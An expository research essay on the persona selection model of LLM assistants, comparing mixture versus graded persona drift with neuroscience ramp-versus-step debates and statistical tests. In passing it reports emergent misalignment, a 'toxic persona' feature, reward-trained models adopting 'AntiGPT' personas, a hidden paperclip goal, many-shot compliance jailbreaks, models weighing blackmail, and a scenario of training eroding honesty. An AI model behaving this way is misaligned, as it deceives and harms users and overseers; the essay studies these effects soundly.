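To predict text well, a model has to predict what the people and characters in it would write. Marks and colleagues therefore hold that pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, teaches the model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Formally, the model learns a distribution over personas, which includes hypotheses about what an AI assistant is like. Post-training, which turns the model into a chat assistant, updates this distribution. Training the model to give a certain answer shifts weight toward hypotheses under which the Assistant would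 give that answer.

The result is still a distribution over versions of the Assistant, so chance and context both influence which one appears in a given conversation. Marks and colleagues say they aren't claiming that the Assistant is one coherent character across contexts. They apply the same reasoning to jailbreaks that fill the prompt with examples of compliance, and regard those examples as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

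The first kind of evidence is how training generalizes. Models trained to write insecure code can also express a wish to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to claim that the United States has 38 states. In both cases, a person who showed the trained behavior would be more likely to show the other behavior too. When the training prompts ask for insecure code, the broad misalignment largely disappears, which makes sense if fulfilling such a request isn't evidence of malice.

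The second kind is behavior that developers had no reason to train. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. When researchers started its reasoning with a sentence about hiding a goal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover.

The third kind of evidence comes from activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The Assistant Axis already exists in models before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions from early in pretraining still steer the finished model.

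This evidence is stronger on where personas come from than on whether they are distinct. An inherited direction could carry a trait that varies by degrees. *R²A* (2026) writes the theory as a formula that makes the gap visible. In simplified form, the probability of a response is

∫ (probability of persona *z* in this context) × (probability of the response from persona *z*) d*z*

The integral adds up the contributions of all possible personas. The persona selection model allows *z* to have only two values or to vary continuously. If *z* has two values, the integral is the mixture from the start of this section. If *z* varies continuously, a slightly more cynical Assistant is a separate persona, and shifting weight from one persona to its neighbors is a gradual change.

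### Doubts and replies

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure whether they are the whole explanation and whether they will remain so as post-training grows. The possibilities range from an underlying model that has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant to a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among personas in a way that serves a goal none of them has, such as keeping users engaged.

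One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments counts against the view that the finished model is purely a predictor of text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a math problem (heads) and a request to help poison a city's water (tails). The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the version before post-training mostly gave the two outcomes near-even odds. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues think several of the competing views can explain this. They also warn that current methods may find features inherited from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is.

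In the discussion under the post, one critic argued that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the theory would also have fit if training on such code had left models harmless. The reply was that the code in the training data looks deliberately harmful, and that the opposite of the bird-name result would be hard to explain. The critic's broader point still holds, because most of the evidence is explanation after the fact. Successful predictions of surprising results would be more convincing.

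Another commenter on the post accepts that early post-training selects a persona but expects heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, to distort that persona instead of selecting another. The commenter draws on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress in which training first changes the meaning of "honest" so that convenient phrasing no longer counts as lying, then makes the model trade off honesty against finishing the task. Replies compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which share an ancestral structure but now look very different. By this analogy, the Assistant would keep its underlying structure but resemble nothing in the pretraining text.

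In the mixture formula, selection changes *w* and distortion changes *μ₀*. The average falls from +1 to 0 if half of the runs move to a persona at −1, but also if training moves every run's Assistant to 0. Behavior can also fail to distinguish selection from distortion. In an example by Marks and colleagues, developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to lie as Alice, who knows what happened, or switch to Bob, who is telling the truth because his knowledge ends in 2020. The comment's prediction comes from a scenario, not an experiment. On the other side, Marks and colleagues report only an intuition that their theory did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

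Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose a third possibility, that harmful training also damages the model's ability to represent different personas. They had models play 100 characters and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before further training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. An average rating would not show this change, because equal numbers of 0s and 5s have the same average as equal numbers of 2s and 3s.

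Sometimes the answers split even within one prompt. For 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question (under 4%), the insecure-code model's ten answers spanned at least four points, compared with two combinations after training on secure code and none before training. Most of the extreme answers therefore reflect differences between characters or questions, not between repeated runs, and aren't evidence of a persona mixture in the sense used here.

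The evidence for collapse itself is mixed. In Qwen3-235B, activations for 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, as the theory predicts, but there was only one training run of each kind. Across four model families, the consistency of repeated answers fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss may come from further training of any kind.

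Misaligned runs may not share one persona either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. Sorting runs by self-description would misclassify the latter as aligned.

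### Three readings of an intermediate projection

At the third turn of the spreadsheet conversation from the first section, the user asks what the assistant does in the evenings. The average projection is 2, halfway between the usual assistant at 4 and the human character at 0. Three situations could produce this average.

In the first case, the trait is at half strength, and every run gives a reply such as "I don't have evenings the way you do, but I'd probably spend them somewhere quiet with a good book." The reply is warmer and more personal than usual, but the model still presents itself as an AI.

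The second is a sample with two kinds of run. In half, the model replies, "I'm an AI, so I don't have evenings. Shall we go back to your totals?" In the other half, it replies, "Mostly I cook, then walk the dog down by the river." No run has a projection near 2, and no reply combines the two answers.

The third is a persona belief that the model holds before it commits to a character. Every run has a projection of 2 just before the reply starts, and many replies begin with "Ha, good question!", which either character could say. The next few words are "I'm an AI" in some runs and "I usually cook" in others, and from then on the text in each run fits only one character.

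| Reading | Projection just before the reply | Projection later in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Half-strength trait | About 2 in every run | About 2 in every run |
| Two kinds of run | 4 in half of the runs, 0 in the other half | The same |
| Persona belief | About 2 in every run | Near 4 in half of the runs, near 0 in the other half |

The average is 2 in every cell. Averaging over the whole reply would also make the last two readings look alike, because the model commits to a character within a few words. The earlier table gave all runs under persona belief the same projections. That holds only for projections taken just before each reply, and only if the earlier replies haven't already favored one character.

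The second reading, that the runs are of two kinds, can hold before the reply starts only if earlier sampled replies have already made their contexts different, because identical contexts give essentially identical activations. When runs share a context, an intermediate value before the first token must be a half-strength trait, a persona belief, or something unrelated to persona that happens to project onto the direction.

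Models that reason in text before answering sometimes name a persona in that reasoning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* examined versions of OpenAI's o3-mini after reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code or incorrect advice. In some chains of thought, the model adopted a "bad boy" persona or mentioned "AntiGPT", while others named no alternative persona. Researchers could sort runs by whether they name a persona and average each group separately. Some runs could be misclassified, because a model can adopt a persona without naming it, and may also mention one without adopting it.

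### Why "continuous or discrete" is a false choice

Persona belief assigns continuous probabilities to discrete personas. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) explains the idea with the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object at the start, but a language model doesn't have to. Suppose its answers so far leave a horse, a cow and an elephant. Each might have a probability of a third, and further answers can change these probabilities by any amount, but nothing in the game is halfway between a horse and an elephant. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the model samples one that fits. The paper adds that the analogy doesn't imply that a model explicitly represents the set of possible characters.

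Small models represent such sets in at least some cases. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on text from artificial processes with a few hidden states. The simplest process they describe repeatedly writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who doesn't know the current step gives each a probability of 1/3. If the observer then sees a 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random digit, so the next step is the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 1 follows, the observer knows that a random digit comes next.

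The next-digit probabilities are 50:50 both at the start, when the observer knows nothing about the step, and at the end, when the observer is certain of it. The logits at a single position can therefore be identical for very different beliefs.

For a harder process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the final 64-number activations to these beliefs, and the map reproduced the fractal. It also worked on the 80% of inputs left out of the fit, and it failed when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input. In another process, many different beliefs give the same next-token probabilities. For that process, distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (*R*² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (0.31), although the researchers had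 to combine activations from all layers. This is strong evidence that small models trained on data with known hidden states represent these beliefs, but it doesn't show that large models treat personas the same way.

If they do, and *p* is the probability of persona B, an activation that encodes *p* linearly has a projection of

(1 − *p*)*μ*₀ + *pμ*₁

This is the mixture formula with *p* in place of *w*, but *p* belongs to one run at one moment, while *w* is a share of many runs. As runs with *p* = 0.5 commit, the average projection stays the same and only the spread grows.

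A belief can itself change abruptly. Suppose each turn adds 1 to the log-odds of persona B, which rise from −4 to 4 over eight turns. If the projection is linear in probability, from 4 when persona A is certain to 0 when persona B is certain, it falls by only 0.40 in the first two turns, by 3.05 in the next four and by 0.40 in the last two. If it is linear in the log-odds, it falls by the same amount every turn. The map that Shai and colleagues fitted is linear in probability, while steering in the experiment by Bigelow and colleagues had a linear effect on the log-odds. Each relationship could hold for the models and directions studied, so a smooth or sudden change in the projection doesn't by itself confirm or rule out a persona belief.

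*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looked for such beliefs in an instruction-tuned model by adding to its context more and more statements that a particular persona would make. It expressed the model's activations as a weighted combination of one vector per persona. With enough statements, the weight on the correct persona reached an average of 0.96 across three personas. But these weights couldn't be checked against the correct probabilities, as Shai and colleagues' results could, because nobody knows what probabilities the model should assign to its personas. A trait that grew stronger with each statement would also move the activations toward that persona's vector.

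## Ramps or steps in neurons: a dispute over the same inference

Neuroscientists have argued for years over whether a smooth average hides sudden switches on individual trials. The dispute concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey brain involved in planning eye movements. Each trial corresponds to one run of a language model, and a neuron's firing rate, the number of electrical pulses (spikes) it produces per second, corresponds to the projection.

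### The moving-dots task

In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some moving together to the left or right and the rest moving at random. The monkey reports the shared direction by looking at one of two targets. Experimenters place one target in the part of the visual field that the recorded neuron responds to. They vary the share of dots that move together, so some trials are easy and others are close to guesswork.

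Averaged over many trials, the firing rate starts to reflect the motion about 200 milliseconds after the dots appear. It then ramps up if the motion favors the neuron's target and down if the motion favors the other one, more steeply when the motion is stronger. The monkeys' accuracy and speed fit a theory in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound, so many researchers took the ramp to be that running total. Huk and Meister (2012), in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, cautioned that such a correlation does not show how the neurons do the computation. If the rate jumps once per trial, at a different time on each, the average also ramps, as it did for the hundred conversations in the previous section.

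### Two models of a single trial

A single trial can't show whether a neuron's firing rate ramps or steps, because the neuron produces too few spikes. Over 100 milliseconds, it fires three spikes on average whether its rate climbs steadily from 20 to 40 spikes per second or jumps from 20 to 40 halfway through.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, therefore fitted two statistical models to the spikes of 40 neurons whose averages ramped. In the ramping model, a hidden variable *x* changes at each time step according to

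new *x* = old *x* + drift + random noise

The drift depends on the direction and strength of the motion. If *x* reaches an upper bound of 1, the firing rate stays fixed for the rest of the trial. Until then, the rate is

log(1 + exp(*γx*))

where *γ* sets the rate at the bound. With *γ* = 50, the rate is 50 spikes per second at *x* = 1, 25 at *x* = 0.5, 0.7 at *x* = 0 and practically zero below that.

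In the stepping model, the neuron starts at one rate and jumps once, at a random time, to a higher or lower rate. The motion affects when the jump happens and in which direction, but not the three rates. Both models treat the spikes as random events that occur at the current rate. Neither fit used the monkey's choices.

The researchers compared the models with the deviance information criterion (DIC), a score that rewards a model for making the observed spikes probable and penalizes it for flexibility. Stepping scored better for 31 of the 40 neurons (78%). Counting only differences above 10, a common threshold for strong support, stepping scored better for 25 neurons and ramping for 6. Both models reproduced the average firing rates fairly well. The stepping model also explained 40% of the variation in the variance across trials, while the ramping model predicted that variance worse than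 a constant would have.

Latimer and colleagues also aligned the trials to the inferred time of each step instead of the start of the motion. The average then showed a sharp jump between two flat stretches instead of a ramp. This picture is persuasive but weak evidence, because Latimer (2015), in the dissertation *Statistical approaches for unraveling the neural code in the visual system*, found the same jump after aligning trials this way for a simulated neuron whose rate really ramped. That neuron still scored correctly as ramping, so the case for steps rested on the model comparison.

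### Objections about timing and other tasks

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"*, argued that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model allowed the change to come at any time, while the ramping model always started at the same moment. The dots moved for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but the monkeys probably used only part of that time to decide. Their accuracy did not improve with longer viewing, and the critics' estimates of how long they had gathered evidence ranged from about 70 to 310 milliseconds. A short ramp could therefore begin at different times on different trials, and one that started late would look more like a step than like the long ramp the ramping model assumed.

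The critics also pointed to data from two other tasks. In one, the monkey answers as soon as it is ready, so researchers can line up the trials at the end of the decision. Lined up this way, the average firing rate ramped, including on slow trials. If neurons stepped when the monkey decided, the average would jump instead, and on slow trials the rate would stay neutral until shortly before the end.

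In the other task, the monkey sees a sequence of shapes, each of which counts for or against a target. A neuron that steps only once per trial should respond less, on average, to each later shape, because it has already stepped on more of the trials. If each shape triggers a step in 20% of the trials where the neuron hasn't yet stepped, the first shape does so in 20% of all trials and the fifth in only 8%. The recorded neurons showed no such decline. This is the stronger objection because it counts against one-time steps whatever the details of either fitted model. But it comes from a different task, in which neurons could behave differently.

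In *Response to Comment* (2016), Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied that the criticism concerned extrapolations they had not made, and that other tasks and possible extensions of the models had no bearing on their finding. This defends the narrow claim that the stepping model described these spikes better than the ramping model they tested. It doesn't show that the neurons step, because a different ramping model might have described the spikes better than the stepping model did.

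### Missing spikes per second

*Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2016) traced much of the result to one feature of the ramping model. When motion favored the other target, the recorded rates fell quickly and then leveled off at about 10 spikes per second. The ramping model could hold the rate at an upper bound but not at a low level, so a falling rate continued to nearly zero. The stepping model avoided this problem by setting its lower rate to 10.

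A single trial shows how much this can matter. In the last 500 milliseconds, a neuron that fires at 10 spikes per second produces five spikes on average. For a trial with exactly five, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data) is higher at a rate of 10 than at a rate of 0.1 by

5 × log(10/0.1) − (10 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 18.1

DIC is based on twice the log-likelihood, so this one trial would add about 36 points in favor of stepping. The median difference for a whole neuron in the original study was 22.1. The fitted ramping model avoided such extreme penalties because its downward drift was too shallow, which made it less accurate early in the trial. In the fitted model, some trials also climbed to the upper bound, so very low and very high rates averaged out to a plateau. That mixture made the predicted variance too large, so Zylberberg and Shadlen did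 not accept the poor fit to the variance as evidence for steps.

They tested the explanation with simulated neurons that all ramped. With the original ramping model, the comparison favored ramping in all but one case. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same rates, the comparison strongly favored stepping. The original study had checked its method on data simulated from the ramping model itself, so those data lacked the late spikes that real neurons produce.

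The recorded neurons fit this account as well. The test favored ramping in five of the nine neurons whose lower rate was below 2 spikes per second, compared with four of the other 31. For the 16 neurons from the task where monkeys answered when ready, removing spikes to bring the lower rate close to zero raised the number for which the test favored ramping from four to eight. Zylberberg and Shadlen concluded that there was no compelling evidence for stepping. They had shown that the test was biased, but they hadn't fitted a corrected ramping model, so their results didn't establish ramping either.

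### The verdict depended on the readout

Zoltowski and colleagues, including Latimer and others from the original team, then built a more flexible ramping model in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons during Decision-Making* (2019). They first changed how both models turned a rate into spikes, and stepping still described more neurons. They then gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and a compressive readout, in which equal increases in the hidden variable raise the firing rate by less and less. With these changes, ramping accounted for roughly as many neurons as stepping.

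The table shows the effect of a baseline alone. The hidden variable falls at the same steady pace in both columns of firing rates. The first column uses the original formula with *γ* = 50. The second uses *γ* = 30 and adds a baseline of 10, so both columns start at 25 spikes per second.

| Hidden variable *x* | Original readout | Readout with a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
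| 0.00 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| −0.25 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| −0.50 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Only the second column levels off where the recorded neurons did. A researcher who assumes the first readout would take the late spikes as evidence against a gradual change in *x*, although *x* changes gradually in both columns. The comparison tested a hidden process and a readout together, and stepping won in 2015 partly because the ramping model used the wrong readout.

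Zoltowski and colleagues also concluded from the new fits that the two kinds of model may differ less than their names suggest. For many neurons, the ramping model needed a lot of random noise in the hidden variable *x*. If that noise has a standard deviation of *s* per time step and there is no drift, *x* takes about 1/*s*² steps on average to move a distance of 1 in either direction. In steps of 10 milliseconds, that is about a second for *s* = 0.1 but only 40 milliseconds for *s* = 0.5. At the higher noise level, a continuous variable can cross its whole range in the time of one or two spikes.

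### When variance and correlation agree

A simpler approach compares statistics such as the variance across trials instead of fitting full models. Accumulated noise makes trials spread apart over time, and the rates at two moments should be correlated in a particular way. In the dissertation, Latimer found that tests based on the mean and variance have limited power to distinguish continuous from discrete changes.

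Adding correlations over time doesn't necessarily help. Take a variable that starts at 0 and accumulates noise without drift, so its variance grows evenly from 0 to 1 over the trial. The covariance between its values at an earlier time *s* and a later time *t*, both measured as fractions of the trial, is *s*, because the two values share only the noise up to *s*. Their correlation is √(*s*/*t*).

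A second variable starts at 0 and jumps once, to +1 or −1 with equal probability, at a random time uniformly distributed over the trial. By time *t*, it has jumped in a fraction *t* of trials, so its variance is *t*. The product of its values at *s* and *t* is 1 if the jump came before *s* and 0 otherwise, so the covariance is again *s* and the correlation √(*s*/*t*). The two processes therefore have the same mean and variance at every time, and the same correlation between every pair of times.

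The jumping and accumulating trials differ in their full distributions. Halfway through, half of the jumping trials are at exactly 0 and a quarter are at each of +1 and −1, while the accumulating trials form a bell curve around 0. A histogram would separate them easily if each trial were measured accurately, but with one or two spikes per trial in a short window, the two histograms could look much the same.

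### Recording many neurons at once

Neurons in LIP that respond to the same place are scattered, so for years researchers could rarely record many of them together (*Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, 2025). A new probe let Steinemann, Stine and colleagues record 54 to 203 neurons at a time in two monkeys over eight sessions (*Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, 2024). They computed a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates, which is the same operation as projecting a language model's activation onto a direction.

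They chose one set of weights to make the sum resemble a straight ramp on each trial, so that choice could itself have produced the ramps. But they got similar single-trial traces with weights that followed the direction along which the average activity varied most, and with a plain average of the 9 to 34 neurons per session that responded to one of the targets.

On single trials, the signal wandered up and down, and the trials spread apart. Its variance and correlations over time were close to those of accumulated noise. By the calculation above, one-time jumps could produce the same pattern, so the signal's link to behavior is more informative. On trials where the monkey answered at least 670 milliseconds after the motion began, the signal between 200 and 500 milliseconds already helped predict both the choice and the response time. The prediction improved over time, and a later sample,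 at 550 milliseconds, accounted for much of what the earlier samples predicted. A running total should behave this way, but a single jump at the end of the decision should not, because the signal would carry no information about the choice before the jump.

This is good evidence that the population's signal changes gradually during a decision, but it doesn't show that each neuron's signal does. Latimer and colleagues had already noted that a population could ramp, even within one trial, if its neurons stepped at different times. If 20 neurons each jump once, their average moves in 20 small steps, which noise and smoothing would blur. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* (2022) describes a simulated circuit in which individual neurons step and the population ramps, but the shapes task is evidence against this combination in real neurons.

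The reverse is also possible: a shared variable could drift while neurons respond to it steeply. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in premotor cortex* (2023), a study of another brain region, starts from the hypothesis that each neuron has its own response curve to one common decision variable. A neuron with a steep curve would appear to step as that variable drifted through the steep part of the curve.

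Even the single weighted sum may be specific to the task. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations in parietal cortex*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to signal with one eye movement that they had decided and to report the choice with a later one. The decision in this task involved more than one representation, as the title indicates. A direction that captures the whole decision process in one task may therefore capture only part of it in another.

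### What carries over to language models

A mistake like the one about late spikes can occur in studies of persona drift. Suppose a projection drifts steadily toward an unwanted persona, but bad replies level off at 80% because some requests always trigger a refusal. A plain logistic readout can't level off there. At a projection of 4 in the earlier logistic example, it gives a good reply a probability of 0.0003, so each good reply lowers its log-likelihood by about 6.4 compared with a model that gives good replies a probability of 0.2. A two-state model that can set its upper rate to 80% would fit much better, even though the projection never jumped. Giving the logistic curve an adjustable ceiling would remove that advantage. Before trusting such a comparison, researchers should simulate gradual drift with the plateaus and noise of their real data and check that the method still identifies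 it as gradual.

Aligning conversations at their apparent switch is equally risky. In the gradual case from the previous section, the projection falls by 0.1 per turn with noise of 0.2. The largest drop between neighboring turns in a 20-turn conversation would average about 0.6. If a researcher aligned every conversation at its largest drop, the average would show a sudden fall six times the true change per turn. Running the same alignment on simulated gradual conversations would reveal the problem.

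Zylberberg and Shadlen thought that experiments were the best way to settle the question for neurons, and language models are much better suited to experiments. Researchers can record all of a model's activations at every token, without having to infer the variable they want to measure from spikes. They can also restart a run from any point and sample many continuations from exactly the same state, which no one can do with a monkey's brain. Researchers must still choose which direction to project the activations onto and how to relate the projection to behavior, but they can test that relationship directly by restarting runs.

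## Measurements that tell the explanations apart

Suppose a researcher runs the same conversation 1,000 times, asks one test question at the end of each run and labels half of the replies bad. Every run may have had a 50% chance of a bad reply. Or half of the runs may have been in a persona that replies badly 95% of the time, and the other half in one that does so 5% of the time. More runs wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, because one yes/no answer per run is only enough to estimate the average rate, which is 50% in both cases. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) expresses the problem as a formula. If a share *α* of the runs has a bad-reply rate of *p*₁ and the rest have a rate of *p*₂, every combination for which *αp*₁ + (1 − *α*)*p*₂ equals 0.5 fits equally well.

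### Two answers per run

With two independent answers from each run, the share of runs in which both are bad is the average of *p*². This equals

(average rate)² + variance of the rates across runs

so the second answer reveals whether the runs differ.

| Rates of bad answers | Both bad | One bad | Neither bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every run | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
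| 0.95 in half of the runs, 0.05 in the rest | 45% | 10% | 45% |

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) uses the first row in reverse. If someone flips each of many coins twice, and a quarter of the coins land heads both times and a quarter tails both times, almost every coin must be close to fair.

Fifty runs are enough to tell 25% from 45%, because the standard error is about 6 percentage points. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. If one persona replies badly 60% of the time and the other 40%, both answers are bad in 26% of runs, and it takes about 7,500 runs for the one-point difference from 25% to equal two standard errors.

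Two answers per run aren't enough to determine the personas' rates. The 45% would also result if 45% of runs always replied badly and the other 55% did so 9.5% of the time. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) shows the same failure in simulated data with two trials per unit, where many solutions fit equally well. Three independent answers per run are enough if the runs fall into two groups, each with a single rate. Without that assumption, a researcher with *t* answers per run can learn only the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*^*t*. Tian and colleagues proved that any method of reconstructing the rates has an expected error above 1/(4*t*) in some cases, however many runs the researcher collects. That bound is 0.125 for two answers and 0.025 for ten.

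### One peak or two

Researchers often look for distinct states by plotting a histogram and counting its peaks. This can go wrong in both directions.

Suppose the projections across runs form a single bell curve with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A steep logistic readout, with a slope of *a* = 10 and a threshold of 2, converts each projection into the probability of a bad reply. That probability is between 0.1 and 0.9 only for projections within 0.22 of the threshold, which is about 17% of runs. It is below 0.1 in 41% of runs and above 0.9 in another 41%. A histogram of these probabilities has two tall peaks, although the projections have only one and no run has two stable states. With a slope of 1, 97% of runs would be between 0.1 and 0.9. For a bell curve centered on the threshold, the second peak appears once the slope times the standard deviation exceeds √2 (about 1.4).

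The two-answer test also can't distinguish the steep readout from the persona mixture, because the steep readout predicts two bad answers in 46% of runs and the persona mixture predicts them in 45%. The test shows that the runs differ, but they could differ in persona or only in which side of a threshold they are on.

Biologists have met this problem in cells. In *Emergence of bimodal cell population responses*, Birtwistle, Rauch and colleagues (2012) exposed human cells to a growth factor and measured how strongly each one activated ERK, a protein that helps control cell growth. After five minutes, the cells formed two groups, "on" and "off". The researchers then simulated three versions of the signaling pathway. One had positive feedback and was bistable, one had no feedback but responded steeply, and one had negative feedback and responded gradually. All three produced two groups when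 protein levels varied between the simulated cells, because this variation gave the cells different thresholds.

The number of peaks in a histogram can also depend on its scale. *In search of noise-induced bimodality* (Kim and Sauro, 2012) shows that data with one peak on a linear scale can have two on a logarithmic scale. In the example with the steep readout, the log-odds have one peak and the probabilities have two, so researchers should plot both.

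The opposite mistake is to take a single peak as evidence against distinct personas. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017) gives the rule that two equal groups merge into one peak when their averages are at most two standard deviations apart. For example, if the usual assistant averages 4 and the human character averages 0, each with a standard deviation of 2.5, the histogram's only peak is at 2, which is neither persona's average.

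To test the projections fairly, the researcher should therefore use the same user messages in every run and read the projection at the last token before the reply. Mixing topics could produce two peaks by itself, since Lu and colleagues recorded different average projections for coding and therapy conversations. As a control, the researcher can assign one persona in the opening instructions and measure the standard deviation of the projection within that persona. If the suspected gap is less than twice that standard deviation, a single peak is uninformative.

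The peaks are more informative when tracked over the conversation. In a pure persona mixture, one peak shrinks and the other grows while both stay in place, whereas in graded change a single peak moves.

### Branching from a frozen prefix

The two-answer test assumes that the answers are independent, but the first answer is in the model's context when it generates the second. Suppose no run has settled into a persona, the first answer is equally likely to be good or bad, and the second matches the first 90% of the time. Both answers are then bad in 45% of runs, the same figure that seemed to indicate two personas.

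Copying of this kind is common. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, showed it advice supposedly from another model, and asked again. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first answer, and 32.5% when the prompt showed "xx" instead.

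Branching avoids the problem by sampling many continuations from the same prefix, which is the text of a run up to just before its first answer. No continuation contains another's answer, so none can copy it. Nearly all the continuations agree if the run had already committed to a persona, but they split about evenly if the agreement within the run came from copying. With 50 continuations from each of four prefixes, commitment might give 48, 2, 47 and 3 bad answers, while copying might give 26, 23, 27 and 24. The continuations are independent once the prefix is fixed, so the formula for two answers applies exactly.

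In the game of 20 questions described earlier, the user can branch by regenerating the reply that names the object. As *Role-Play with Large Language Models* points out, the model sometimes names a different object, which it couldn't do if it had settled on one at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns a shorter form of the game into a web application for students. The test can mislead if the model wrote the object down in hidden reasoning and the interface discards that reasoning before regenerating, because the model then looks as if it had never settled on an object. The frozen prefix therefore has to contain everything the model had available, including hidden reasoning and any stored attention results from steered tokens.

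Prefixes should also come from the model's own runs. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were considering blackmail. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby text 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had generated at that point. The handwritten ones also changed the final decision much less. A researcher who handwrites an opening for a persona could therefore wrongly conclude that the opening doesn't commit the model to anything.

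The judge is another source of false commitment. If it consistently misreads one kind of reply, all continuations of a prefix may get the same wrong label. Asking the judge again barely helps. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge each item ten times, and the repeated judgments were strongly correlated. If the correlation is *ρ*, *N* judgments carry as much information as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. In the balanced half of their data, ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Human labels for a subset of the replies are a better use of the budget.

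### Do equal projections lead to equal outcomes?

Branching can also test whether the projection captures what matters for behavior. Chemists who simulate reactions have a standard way to do this. They describe a reaction by one number, choose many configurations with the same value, and run many simulations from each. The fraction of a configuration's simulations that reach the products before returning to the starting materials is called its committor. If the number describes the reaction well, the configurations have similar committors. A wide or many-peaked distribution of committors is a clear sign that the number was a poor choice, according to *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* (2020).

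For a language model, the researcher collects prefixes from different runs that have the same projection and the same final user message, then branches from each. If half of the prefixes lead to bad replies almost every time and the other half almost never do, the projection must leave out something that affects the replies, as it does for the activations (3, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3) in the earlier example. This would rule out a steep response to that projection, though the replies could still respond steeply to some other variable.

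Part of the spread is just sampling noise, as *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* (2020) points out. With *N* continuations per prefix and an average rate of *m*, the observed variance is

true variance + (*m*(1 − *m*) − true variance)/*N*

If every prefix has a true rate of 0.5, sampling noise alone gives estimates from 20 continuations per prefix a standard deviation of 0.11. If the observed standard deviation is 0.45, almost all of the spread comes from real differences between prefixes.

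The projections also have to match closely. With a slope of 10, prefixes 0.2 below and 0.2 above the threshold have rates of 0.12 and 0.88, so a loose match could make a good projection look incomplete.

Another check needs only existing runs. If the projection captures everything relevant, how a run arrived at a value shouldn't affect what happens next. *Pathways to self-organization* (2016) reports a case where it did, in simulated freezing, using the size of the largest crystal as the tracked value. The time between returns to the same size became shorter with repeated visits, which wouldn't have happened if size alone determined what came next. In conversations, one can compare what happens next in runs that reach the same projection value from above and from below.

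### Following single runs

To see whether the projection itself jumps, researchers need to plot it token by token in each run, align the runs on the moment of change, and average the projections around that moment. It is better to identify the moment from the behavior, such as the first reply in which the model claims to be human, because aligning on the largest drop in projection can create a false jump.

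This method can also mislead. If a random dip in the projection helps cause the human reply, the chosen moments will tend to coincide with dips, and even a gradual decline will show a small notch. To control for this, one can simulate gradual runs in which behavior depends on the noisy projection, align them in the same way, and measure the notch. A jump in the real data has to be clearly larger than the simulated notch.

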